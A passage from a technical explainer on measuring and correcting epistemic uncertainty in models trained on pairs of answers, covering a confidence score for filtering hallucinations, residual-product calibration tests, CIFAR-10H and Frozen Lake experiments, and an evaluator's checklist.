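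Clustering has trouble with true statements that people rarely make. About a tenth of the model's answers on digit 236 should be that the digit's name has five letters, and about as many on digit 2506 should be that the digit is even. The two clusters are about the same size, although the first statement is true and the second has only about a 50% chance of being true.

The comparison favours C in one respect, because a given statement has the same probability for every digit it is true of, which is the condition that makes the bound exact. Clustering also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a lookup table of equivalent sentences. With real text, a program would have to determine which sentences are equivalent.

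### Scores for a learned and an unlearned digit

Each C in this table comes from the log-probabilities beside it. The last column gives the share of the ten digits for which the statement is true.

| Digit | Answer | Before | After | C | True of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2506 | "That's an even number" | −3.671 | −3.042 | 0.53 | 5 in 10 |
| 2506 | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | −5.281 | −4.020 | 0.28 | 3 in 10 |
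| 2506 | "That's the number six" | −4.649 | −3.403 | 0.29 | 1 in 10 |
| 2506 | "That's spelled S E V E N" | −6.109 | −3.747 | 0.09 | 1 in 10 |
| 236 | "Sure, it's spelled with 5 letters" | −4.783 | −4.739 | 0.96 | 3 in 10 |
| 236 | "That's eight" | −2.858 | −2.905 | 1.05 | 1 in 10 |

In the first row, self-cheating raised the probability from 2.5% to 4.8%, an increase of 0.629 in log-probability. C is therefore e^−0.629 = 0.53, close to the proportion of digits that are even, which is one half. The statement that the digit's name has five letters is true of three, seven and eight, and its C of 0.28 is close to 3 in 10. A nearly identical statement about digit 236, which the model knows is true, has a C of 0.96.

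"That's the number six" has a C of 0.29. A model with no idea of the digit would give it 0.1, so this model treated six as much more likely than most other digits. It may have learned something from the 24 or so requests about digit 2506, or it may have been miscalibrated, but one digit isn't enough to tell which.

The change in log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a developer can also see which words caused the change. Johnson and colleagues found that self-cheating usually hardly changed the probability of the opening words but raised the probability of the words that stated a fact about the digit.

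For the learned digit, the noise in C is large enough to affect the choice of threshold. Of the ten printed true answers about digit 236, three have a C more than 0.05 away from 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would reject them. A threshold of 0.2 would accept all ten and still reject every guess about digit 2506 in the table.

### Scores in the thousands

C can't exceed 1 for a calibrated model, but some scores were far above 1. On digit 2506, the model once wrote "That's spelled E two". The log-probability of this malformed answer fell from −11.261 to −19.752 with self-cheating, which gives a C of about 4,900. On digit 236, it once wrote "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", and C was about 15,000.

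The second of these was an error. The model gave the sentence a probability of about one in 8,000 as a first answer, but about one in 100 million as a second answer when the first was the same sentence. No calibrated model could do this, because if nobody ever gives an answer, a calibrated model assigns it zero both times, and if people give it for some inputs in the group, its appearance as the first answer makes it more likely as the second. The model predicted the second answer more accurately than the first, which made the comparison unreliable. Johnson and colleagues attribute such outliers to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of sentences.

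When the possible answers are a short list of labels, developers can prevent some of these errors through the model's design. A calibrated pair predictor must give a pair the same probability in either order, and its variances can't be negative. Johnson and colleagues build the symmetry into their image classifiers and penalise negative variances in training. They don't know a practical way to enforce either property for sentences, so the pi model was trained without them being enforced.

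The theorem gives no guidance on scores above 1. The researchers tried four ways of ranking answers, which all agree when C is below 1. Lower values mean more trust:

| Answer | C | 1 − C | Distance of C from 1 | 1 − C, with C capped at 1 | 1 − (C or 1/C, whichever is smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's an even number" (guess) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" (true) | 1.16 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.14 |
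| "That's spelled E two" (malformed) | 4,900 | −4,899 | 4,899 | 0 | nearly 1 |

Using 1 − C ranks the malformed answer first, so a very strict threshold leaves only outliers and the hallucination rate is high. Capping C at 1 treats the malformed answer as perfectly reliable. Johnson and colleagues recommend the distance from 1, |1 − C|, and accept an answer only if this is at most β. This changes nothing for a calibrated model. In their model, answers with C between 1 and 2 were usually correct and those with extremely large C were usually wrong, so the method removes the worst outliers but also some correct answers.

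*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which applies pair prediction to numerical answers, handles its signal similarly. It takes the absolute value, so a shift in either direction counts as a sign of uncertainty.

Even with this repair, a false answer can get a C close to 1 by accident, and a program that searches for answers with good scores will find such errors. Suppose that on some question every honest guess fails the threshold, but one draw in 1,000 is a false answer that happens to pass. A filter that draws one answer per question gives a false answer to about one such question in 1,000 and declines the others. Resampling until an answer passes gives a false answer every time.

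The theorem covers resampling and filtering equally when the model is calibrated, so the whole difference between them comes from miscalibration, which matters more as a program examines more candidates. A safe reply limits the errors this causes. In the pi data, "Reply hazy, try again" has the same probability for every digit, so its C should be close to 1. If the model gives this reply in one draw out of 100 and an answer that passes by accident in one out of 1,000, resampling ends with the safe reply about ten times out of eleven.

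Choosing the most probable answer that passes also helps, because slips tend to have very low probabilities. Choosing the answer with the highest C would be the worst policy, because it directly selects the outliers. Training a model to produce answers with a good C is another form of search, so it would probably have the same problem.

### Crossing a lake with a hidden hazard

The other sequence experiment uses paths instead of sentences. In *Frozen Lake*, an agent walks across a grid to a goal and can take a shortcut over a lake of nine squares, one of which is unsafe. The unsafe square changes from episode to episode. Going straight across the middle of the lake earns 20 points, and walking around it earns 19.

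Johnson and colleagues computed expert behaviour for each position of the patch. The experts choose somewhat at random, favour paths that earn more, and never step on the unsafe square. A transformer with 85 million parameters learned to imitate pairs of their paths, but its input showed the patch in only half the examples. When the patch was hidden, a plain imitator would sometimes walk onto the unsafe square, which is an extreme case of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

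If the patch is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares, a path over three of them will cross it in a third of the episodes, and no expert would take the path in those episodes. By the theorem, the share of hallucinations can't exceed 1 − C, so a calibrated model that can't see the patch must give this path a C of at most 0.67. The limit is 8/9, or about 0.89, for a path that touches only one lake square. A threshold of 0.05 requires a C of at least 0.95, so it should exclude every path that touches the lake.

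The trained model behaved this way in the examples that Johnson and colleagues plotted. They accepted paths with |1 − C| of at most 0.05 and tried two of the rules: resampling, and searching 6,400 samples for the most probable path that passes. When the model was shown the patch, resampling produced a variety of paths much like the experts', and the search chose one across the lake. When it was not shown the patch, both rules rejected the paths that crossed the lake and kept only those that went around it. The training data contained no unsafe steps.

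This result depends on the unsafe square being in the same position for both paths in a pair. If the researchers had drawn a new position for each path, a calibrated model would have given a C of 1 to a crossing that is unsafe one time in three.

Johnson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They show sample paths but don't report how often the rules failed. They do mention that the strict threshold occasionally rejected safe paths, even when the patch was visible to the model.

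## Checking whether the reported uncertainty is right

A model trained on pairs can still misreport its uncertainty, as the scores in the thousands showed. An evaluator can measure the error by collecting more pairs, keeping them out of training and comparing them with the model's outputs. The same check works on ensembles, Bayesian models and anything else that reports a probability and a variance, regardless of training method.

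### The residual-product test

Take a question with two possible answers, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model gives "yes" a probability of p̂, the true probability is p, and two people answer independently with y₁ and y₂. The residual of an answer is y − p̂, which averages to p − p̂. Because the answers are independent given the question, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

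average of (y₁ − p̂) × (y₂ − p̂) = (p − p̂)².

The result is the squared error of the prediction, although nobody has observed p. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.5:

| Answers | Probability | Product of the residuals |
|---|---|---|
| two yeses | 0.81 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| one of each | 0.18 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 |
| two noes | 0.01 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |

The average product of the two people's residuals is 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16, which is 0.4². Squaring one person's residual would give 0.25 regardless of the true probability, because the square includes the variation in the answers.

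Each product in this example is either 0.25 or −0.25, so a single pair gives almost no information and the evaluator has to average many. Estimating the squared error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 pairs if a prediction of 50% is correct, but only about 90 if a prediction of 5% is correct, because the products vary less.

To test the reported variance V, the evaluator groups the held-out questions into bins by V and compares the average V in each bin with the average product. If V averages 0.04 in a bin where the products average 0.16, the model's predictions there are typically off by 40 percentage points, rather than the 20 that V implies.

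For a longer list of labels, the evaluator can turn each label into a yes-or-no question, such as "cat" or "not cat". Johnson and colleagues suggest the same reduction for training. Whole sentences are harder to check. If people write a sentence one time in 1,000, two people will both write it one time in a million, so no practical set of pairs is large enough to test V for that sentence.

An evaluator can still test a feature of the answers, such as whether they call the digit odd. The evaluator draws many pairs of answers from the model and measures p̂, the share of answers that have the feature, and the share of pairs in which both answers have it. V is the second share minus p̂². This tests whether the model knows how people answer on that point, but it doesn't test the confidence C of individual sentences. To test C, the evaluator has to sort answers by C and count the false ones, as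 in the pi experiment.

The test depends on the quality of the held-out pairs. If 10% of second answers in the training data are copies of the first, a model reports a variance of 0.025 for a fair coin instead of 0. A held-out set with the same share of copies won't reveal the error, because its products also average 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.025. If money is short, it makes sense to spend more per pair on the held-out set than on the training set.

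### Right numbers and right order

An uncertainty signal is calibrated if its numbers are right, and it ranks well if worse predictions get higher uncertainty. A signal can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin in a mix of equal numbers of fair coins and biased coins, which land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The squared error between the predicted and true probabilities is 0 for the fair coins and 0.16 for the biased ones.

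| Reported variance | Fair coins | 90/10 coins | Numbers right? | Order right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the true squared error | 0 | 0.016 | no | yes |
| the same value for every coin | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes | no |

The second signal passes a calibration test because the squared error averages 0.08 across all the coins for which the model reports 0.08. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should report exactly this. But the signal doesn't help someone who wants to discard the worst predictions.

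A developer who plans to decline, say, the most uncertain tenth of questions only needs the questions ranked correctly by uncertainty. The uncertainty values themselves need to be accurate when a decision depends on comparing them with a cost. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic deciding which borderline patients to refer to specialists. Referring a patient with a true probability p is worth 2 × (p − 0.5)² − 0.06.

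Some of the patients are ambiguous, with p close to 0.5, and referring them loses about 0.06. The others belong to one of two hidden subtypes, with p near 0.12 or 0.88, and referring them gains about 0.23. The model predicts about 50% for everyone. It reports a variance of about 0.01 for the ambiguous patients. For patients in the hidden subtypes, it reports about 0.06, but the true variance is about 0.145.

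The model ranks the patients correctly, and a clinic that refers everyone with a positive expected gain makes good decisions. But the gain calculated from the model's numbers for a hidden-subtype patient is only 2 × 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.06. If the specialists are busy and the clinic refers only patients with an expected gain above 0.1, it refers almost none of the hidden-subtype patients, who would each gain 0.23. When Ciosek and colleagues corrected the numbers with held-out pairs, the clinic's decisions were close to the best possible at every threshold of zero or more.

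### Fifty labels per picture

CIFAR-10H makes a more direct check possible, because each picture has over 50 human labels. The share of people who chose a label can stand in for its true probability. (The substitute is imperfect. For a picture that divides people evenly, a share based on 50 labels has a variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005.)

Johnson and colleagues trained networks to predict two random people's labels for the same picture, with an output for each of the 100 possible pairs of labels. They first trained every model on CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each picture in the much larger original training set. They then used 5,000 CIFAR-10H pictures for further training and tuning, and the other 5,000 for testing.

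Their main measure was second-order calibration error, the difference between the reported variance and the true squared error. They computed it in 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, averaged over the bins, and summed over the ten classes. All results are averages over eight training runs with different random seeds.

The other methods used the same two labels as separate training examples. A "naive" baseline treated all uncertainty as ignorance and reported p̂ × (1 − p̂). The researchers used SNGP, a network design with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer, both as a comparison method and as the basis of one of their pair predictors.

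| Method | Calibration error | Reported variance | True squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive network | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 93.9% |
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 94.9% |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 88.5% |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 94.9% |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 93.4% |
| Pair predictor, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 93.6% |
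| Pair predictor, SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 94.9% |

The ensemble's calibration error, 0.039, equals the difference between its average squared error and its average reported variance, which can only happen if it underestimated its error in practically every bin. The ordinary pair predictor also underestimated its error, by about a quarter, while the SNGP version's average estimate was almost exactly right. Training on pairs caused little or no loss of accuracy.

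In a harder variant, Johnson and colleagues added extra classes, which made people's labels more varied, and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each picture, which made the networks more likely to underfit. They trained and tested all the models again:

| Method | Calibration error | Reported variance | True squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive network | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
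| Evidential network | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair predictor, ordinary network | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair predictor, SNGP | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's true error nearly tripled, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014 and its first-order calibration error was 0.03 on both versions. A developer who watched only those two numbers could not have known that the model had become much worse.

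The comparison is reasonably fair to the competing methods. Johnson and colleagues tuned every method for the likelihood of its predictions. They did not tune for second-order calibration, because a developer with ordinary data couldn't. But the task has a short list of labels, so the result may not hold for sentences.

### An interval for the true probability

With a calibrated pair predictor, V also gives a range for the true probability. Johnson and colleagues prove (as their Theorem 4.2) that the average V equals the average squared error over any set of answers that a program selects using only the model's outputs. They also prove that, for any failure rate β between 0 and 1,

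share of cases in which p̂ is off by √(V/β) or more ≤ β.

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known variance strays far from its mean. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for many coins and reports a variance of 0.0004. With β = 0.05, the inequality gives a margin of √(0.0004/0.05) ≈ 0.09, so at least 95% of these coins have a true chance between 41% and 59%.

The interval is useful only when the variance is small, because the formula must hold for every distribution with that variance, including ones in which most predictions are perfect and a few are very wrong. For the 90/10 coins, V is 0.16 and the formula gives 1.79, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1, although the prediction is off by exactly 0.4 for every coin. To put the true probability within 10 percentage points in 95% of cases, V has to be 0.0005 or less.

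### Correcting a model that misreports its errors

Theorem 4.2 assumes a calibrated model, which no developer can take for granted. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues' Algorithm 1 removes the assumption with the help of N held-out pairs:

1. Choose a floor ε for the variance, and replace any V below ε with ε.
2. For each pair, divide the product of the residuals by this variance to get a ratio s.
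3. Compute a confidence interval for the average of s, with a chance α that the interval misses it.
4. Take the upper end of the interval, γ, as a correction factor.

If V is right and above the floor, s averages 1. If the model reports V = 0.04 for the 90/10 coins, each s is 6.25 or −6.25 and the average is 0.16/0.04 = 4, so the true variance is four times the reported one.

Theorem 4.6 states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of held-out pairs,

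share of inputs for which p̂ is off by √(γ × max(V, ε)/β) or more ≤ β.

This holds because s has the same average as (p̂ − p)² ÷ max(V, ε), the ratio of the true squared error to the reported one. The ratio is never negative, so it can reach 1/β times its average on at most a share β of inputs. With probability at least 1 − α, γ is at least as large as that average, so the ratio exceeds γ/β on at most a share β of inputs.

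This argument holds regardless of how the true probabilities vary from input to input or how good the model is. Barber showed that no procedure can give informative intervals with this generality from one result per input, so the second answer matters. However, a poor model still gets wide intervals, and if it can't distinguish inputs with different probabilities, more pairs will never shrink the intervals to a point.

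### The price in pairs

The simplest way to get the confidence interval in step 3 is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the smallest and largest values that s could take. The product of the residuals lies between −1 and 1, so s lies between −1/ε and 1/ε, and the margin is

(2/ε) × √(ln(2/α)/(2N)).

Johnson and colleagues' main example has a million pairs, a variance floor of 0.02² = 0.0004 and α = 0.05. The ratio s can then range from −2,500 to 2,500, and the margin is 5,000 × √(3.69/2,000,000) = 6.8. For a model whose reported variances are exactly right, the correction factor should be 1, but Hoeffding's inequality gives about 7.8. Where the model reports a variance of 0.0004, the 95% interval widens from ±9 percentage points to ±25. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4.6 billion pairs.

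A higher floor is much cheaper:

| Floor | Margin with 10,000 pairs | Margin with 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02² | 68 | 6.8 |
| 0.05² | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.1² | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.5² | 0.11 | 0.011 |

But a high floor discards information from the model's own estimates. The variance of a yes-or-no probability can't exceed 0.25, so a floor of 0.5² gives every input an interval of the same width. The guarantee still holds on average, but the intervals are too wide for easy inputs and may be too narrow for hard ones.

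When Johnson and colleagues tried a very low floor of 0.001², the correction factor became enormous because their model wasn't perfectly calibrated. If the model reports a variance of 0.000001 for an input and is off by 0.03, that input contributes a ratio of 900 to the average.

Betting-based intervals use the pairs more efficiently. The method places imaginary bets against many candidate values for the average of s, on terms that would make no profit on average if the candidate were correct. A large profit rules the candidate out. The method benefits from the observed ratios usually being much smaller than their theoretical limits. For predictions near 50% with a floor of 0.02², for example, s is about 625 or −625, whereas its upper limit is 2,500. With a million such pairs, ordinary sampling error is about 1.2, compared with the 6.8 margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

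Johnson and colleagues found the betting-based intervals considerably tighter in their tests. These intervals take more computation, and they computed them only with fewer than ten million pairs. An evaluator with a few thousand pairs can expect a useful estimate of the average error, but not tight guarantees for the inputs where the model is most confident.

### Estimating the calibration error without bins

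The choice of bins affects any measured calibration error. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel inside a bin if there are few bins, but each bin contains too few pairs if there are many. The evaluator has to make some choice like this, because a model that outputs continuous numbers rarely gives two inputs exactly the same report, and Ciosek and colleagues show that without extra structure the estimate may not improve no matter how many pairs the evaluator collects.

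For yes-or-no outcomes, their alternative is to add a little random noise, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, to both the mean m and the variance σ² that the model reports for each input. Inputs with similar reports then overlap, and the relation between reports and outcomes becomes smooth enough for a polynomial to approximate closely.

The evaluator fits one polynomial in m and σ² to the first answers and another to the product y₁ × y₂, which is 1 only if both people say yes. The first, η₁, estimates how often people say yes to inputs with a given report. The second, η₂, estimates how often two people both do. For a calibrated model, η₁ equals m and η₂ equals m² + σ². The calibration error is the average of the two discrepancies:

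error = average of |η₁ − m| + average of |η₂ − (m² + σ²)|.

If a model reports 50% and a variance of 0 for the 90/10 coins, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. (This measure also counts errors in the mean, and it doesn't sum over classes, so its values aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10H results.)

Ciosek and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of noise, the error of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)^1.5/√n, where n is the number of pairs, and that no method can do better than 1/√n. Going from 10,000 pairs to 40,000 would reduce the error by about 38% at the first rate and by half at the second.

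The fitted polynomials can also be used to correct the model, a method the researchers call second-order Platt scaling. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a curve that converts a model's scores into observed frequencies. The second-order version replaces the reported mean with η₁ and the reported variance with η₂ − η₁². For the 90/10 coins, this raises the variance from 0 to 0.16 and leaves the mean at 0.5.

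The guarantees apply only to the model with the noise added, so a developer who relies on them has to deploy that version. They are also of little use at ordinary sample sizes. With 20,000 pairs and a noise setting of 1/64, which the researchers used in their experiments, the theorem's formula gives a polynomial of degree 1,615 in each variable, with about 2.6 million coefficients. The resulting bound is larger than the largest possible calibration error. The experiments used much simpler polynomials, and the case for the method at realistic sizes depends on how well those worked.

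Correction with pairs worked well in simulation. Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on just 24 examples, so its disagreement was almost useless for predicting its error. They then corrected its predictions using 20,000 pairs and polynomials of degree 12. The calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. The correlation between the reported and true variance rose from 0.10 to 0.74, so the correction improved the ranking of cases by uncertainty as well as the reported values. Some of the fall in calibration error may come from correcting the mean, which single answers could also have done. Few developers will have 800 times as many pairs for correction as examples for training.

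Another test used real votes from a crowdsourced dataset on weather sentiment, with 300 items and 20 votes on each. Workers were closely divided on half the items and nearly unanimous on the rest. An auditor who has time to check 5% of the items wants to find those on which two new workers would disagree.

| Method of choosing items | Disagreements found per 100 items checked |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores, or corrections based on one score | about 26 |
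| First-order scaling with both scores | 30.9 |
| Second-order scaling with both scores | 46.4 |
| Oracle that knows the true probabilities | 49.8 |

The result shows how much a second answer can help, but the researchers designed the task to make it especially helpful. They attached a provisional label to each item and asked how often workers would agree with it. Half of the nearly unanimous items got the wrong label, so agreement averaged about 50% in both groups and gave first-order scaling little information for telling them apart. They also constructed the two uncertainty scores so that only the combination of them distinguished the groups. Second-order scaling came close to the theoretical maximum of 50 disagreements per 100 items, but a real model's scores could be more or less informative.

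### Calibration methods that use single labels

Two other papers from 2026 try to improve trust in epistemic uncertainty using one held-out label per input. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines epistemic calibration for models that output a distribution over probabilities. This property requires that, among all inputs that get the same distribution, the outcome occurs with a frequency equal to the distribution's mean.

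Hoarau's test is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model's mean prediction is 50% for two equal-sized groups of inputs, but it reports a larger variance for one of them. If the outcome occurs 60% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense because the outcome occurs 50% of the time overall. It fails Hoarau's test, which checks each group separately.

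Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Draw a probability from the reported distribution and square its distance from the observed frequency. For an epistemically calibrated model, the average of this square equals the reported variance. But for any distribution,

average squared distance = variance + (frequency − mean)².

Subtracting the reported variance leaves only the error in the mean, so the test can't detect a wrong variance. A model that reports 50% for the 90/10 coins gets a perfect score whether it reports a variance of zero or 0.25. This is expected, because the test uses single labels.

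Hoarau's comparison of existing methods should be read with the same caution. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, turned into ten yes-or-no tasks, MC-Dropout and DropConnect, which randomly switch off parts of a network, did well, while random forests did worst among the methods that suit the definition. These scores measure whether the mean predictions are right within finely divided groups, not whether the reported variances match the squared errors.

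*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) corrects an ensemble's reported uncertainty by adjusting two constants. One makes each network's predictions more or less extreme, and the other increases or decreases the disagreement between the networks. The method tries many combinations and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on held-out labels.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, averages the networks' predictions and then uses a single constant to make the average more or less extreme. Heiss and colleagues found that this often improved log loss but had no effect on two measures of ranking, because it leaves the predictions in the same order. Their two constants improved both log loss and ranking. On 12 text classification datasets, they reduced log loss by up to 15% and one of the ranking errors by up to 40% compared with existing methods. A corrected ensemble of five models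 often did better than an uncorrected ensemble of 50.

To check the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, they compared ensembles trained on 10% and 100% of the data. With more data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-model ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend. This is the right pattern, but an ensemble whose estimates were all ten times too small would show it too. None of the six measures in their main results compares the reported variance with the true squared error.

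In the coin example, log loss can't show whether the reported uncertainty is right. Suppose half the networks in an ensemble predict 90% for every coin and half predict 10%. The average stays at 50% however much the program stretches or shrinks the disagreement, so every setting has the same log loss. The program therefore can't use log loss to choose between a variance of 0.16 and one of 0.01.

| Method | Labels per held-out input | Result if a model reports 50% and zero variance for the 90/10 coins |
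|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | 2 | finds an error of 0.16 and corrects the variance to 0.16 |
| Hoarau | 1 | finds no error |
| Heiss and colleagues | 1 | leaves the predictions and the variance unchanged |

For a developer who has only single labels, JUCAL improves an existing ensemble's predictions and its ranking of inputs by uncertainty, with little compute. Hoarau's test can find errors in the mean that an ordinary calibration chart would not show. To confirm that the variance is right, the developer needs pairs of labels for the same input.

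### Individual questions and new kinds of question

Even a model that passes every test can be badly wrong about a particular question. The theorems limit only the share of all questions for which the interval fails. If 5% of a medical assistant's questions concern drug interactions, a 95% interval could fail on every one of those and still meet its guarantee. The 95% is not a probability for any single fixed question, because that question's true p is either inside the interval or not.

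Testing topics separately reduces this risk, but each topic needs its own pairs. The evaluator should also choose the topics before looking at the results, because even if the reported uncertainty is right for all of 100 topics, about five will fail a test at the 95% level by chance.

The guarantees also hold only for the population the held-out questions came from. Suppose a model has learned that the coins from a mint are fair, and correctly reports 50% with zero variance. If the mint switches to 90/10 coins that look the same, the model will still report zero variance when the true figure is 0.16. The harder version of CIFAR-10H did not test this, because Johnson and colleagues trained the models on the altered pictures too.

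Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. In Johnson and colleagues' one-dimensional example, nearly all the training inputs were close to 0. Far from 0, neither the training loss nor the theorems constrain the pair predictor's output, so the variance it reports can be much too low. A network that has never seen such an input may extend a pattern from inputs where seeing one answer didn't help predict the other.

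Ensembles have some advantage here, since their members tend to disagree more where data are scarce, but the size of the disagreement isn't reliable. In a small example by Heiss and colleagues, the networks disagreed more and more outside the range of the data but remained overconfident there until the researchers scaled up the disagreement. A developer could use both signals, V to detect underfitting on familiar questions and disagreement to detect unfamiliar ones. Neither replaces testing on new pairs from the new population, where the residual-product test works as well as it did on the old one.

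### A checklist for evaluators

1. Choose questions like those the model will face in use, and have two people from the relevant pool answer each one separately. Look for copied answers before doing anything else.
2. Keep these pairs out of training and tuning. Save the model's p̂ and V for every question before looking at the answers.
3. If the answers are free text, define a few yes-or-no features that matter to users, and estimate p̂ and V for each feature by drawing pairs of answers from the model.
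4. Check the mean predictions with an ordinary calibration chart. If they are wrong, part of the squared error comes from that and not from the model's inability to tell inputs apart.
5. Compare the average residual product with the average V, first over all questions and then in bins sorted by V. For predictions near 50%, allow about 2,400 pairs per bin for a margin of 0.01. Ten bins take 48,000 labels, which would cost about $2,400 at five cents each.
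6. Test the order separately. Remove the questions with the highest V, a tenth at a time, and see whether the average product falls among those that remain. To test C, remove the answers with C furthest from 1 and count the false answers among the rest.
7. Repeat the comparison for each topic on which mistakes would be costly, using a list of topics drawn up in advance.
8. If the numbers are wrong, fit a correction such as second-order Platt scaling to half of the pairs and test it on the other half.
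9. If a decision depends on a formal interval, fix ε, α and β beforehand and run Algorithm 1 on pairs that played no part in the correction. Use a betting-based interval unless the number of pairs makes it too slow.
10. Collect new pairs and start again whenever the model, the users' questions or the people it imitates change.

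## Getting a similar signal without paired training data

Most people who use a language model have no paired answers to train it on. They can still show the model an answer and see whether its predictions change, or sample several answers and see whether they agree. If they have an answer key, they can train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right.

Researchers usually score these signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the signal ranks answers, not whether the uncertainty values are accurate.

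### Showing the model an answer

Self-cheating only requires a prompt that gives the model an answer to a question and asks the question again, so anyone can try it on an ordinary model. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) uses repeated prompting of this kind and derives a bound from information theory.

As with a pair predictor, multiplying the probabilities of the two answers gives a distribution over pairs. The true distribution is p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, splits exactly into three parts:

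divergence from the truth = mutual information + error in the first answer + error in the second answer.

Mutual information measures how much the model's second answer depends on its first. The two errors are the divergences of each answer's own probabilities from p. Because they can't be negative, the mutual information is a lower bound on the total divergence, and computing it requires neither p nor a calibrated model. For a pair predictor that can't tell the 90/10 coins apart, the bound is 0.22 and the total divergence is 1.24.

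However, the bound applies to the pair, while a user wants to know about the first answer. Suppose a model correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but raises this to 80% after seeing a head because it tends to repeat what is in its context. The mutual information is 0.19, almost as high as for the 90/10 coins. The bound still holds, because the model's distribution over pairs is wrong. But the first prediction was correct, so a program that declined to answer would do so needlessly. C is also nearly the same in both cases, at 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 for the fair coin and 0.5/0.82 = 0.61 for the 90/10 coins, so it would be misleading too.

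Ordinary training encourages this habit of copying. When a passage occurs twice in one document, the second occurrence usually continues like the first, because it is a quotation, a repeated heading or the same author making the same claim. Independent answers by two people who haven't read each other's work are much rarer. Training on pairs penalises copying, but web pages rarely contain cases where copying is a mistake.

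### The in-context test

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether models copy more from the prompt when they lack knowledge. They first trained a model with about 100 million parameters on a small artificial task. Some questions had a fixed random answer, others got a new random answer each time, and a marker in the question showed which kind it was. The prompt sometimes included an earlier answer to the same question. The trained model copied that earlier answer if the question was marked as having a fixed answer, even when the earlier answer was wrong, and ignored it if the question was marked as having a new answer each time.

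This shows that a transformer can learn to copy selectively. But the training data contained repeated questions with independent answers, so training on it was already close to training on pairs.

For real text, they used LLaMA models and looked at single tokens:

1. Take a passage and the tokens that the model considers most likely to come next.
2. For each candidate, build a prompt from the passage, the candidate, a marker that starts a new document, and the passage again.
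3. Measure the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is low if the model settles on one token.
4. Use the lowest entropy among the candidates as the signal. A low value suggests that the model lacked knowledge and took the hint.

Nobody knows the true distribution for such text, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the large model was nearly certain, and as aleatoric where both models were about equally unsure.

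The AUROC for telling the two categories apart was 0.68–0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.52–0.56 for the small model's original entropy. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it was 0.61. These tests were easier than real use because they left out tokens between the two categories and used equal numbers of tokens from each. Each candidate requires one more run over a prompt twice as long, but using just the most likely candidate reduced the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.65.

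The test failed on Pythia, another family of models, with an AUROC of 0.53–0.54. Pythia models tended to repeat the context word for word whatever the prompt was. Ahdritz and colleagues didn't find a definite cause, but they suspect that the markers separating documents in training are responsible. Removing the marker from LLaMA's prompts cut the AUROC to 0.56. When they replaced the likely candidates with random tokens, the AUROC was still 0.61, so part of the signal doesn't depend on showing the model a plausible answer.

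Habitual copying also distorts confidence scores based on token probabilities. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studied agents that search the web over several turns and found that 78–92% of the tokens they generated were copied from the context. Copied tokens get high probabilities, so impossible questions received 82–97% of the score's peak value.

Someone with a larger model can use it to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the smaller model's internal activations as input. Probes add almost no computation per answer. In the same tests on LLaMA, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.94 on Wikipedia text and 0.79–0.88 on code, forum posts and parliamentary proceedings. Including the borderline tokens lowered the AUROC on Wikipedia to about 0.83. In natural proportions, where tokens with epistemic uncertainty are rare, a probe trained to predict the larger model's entropy found only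 14% of them, and 30% of the tokens it flagged were false alarms. Probes also can't flag gaps in knowledge that the larger model shares.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

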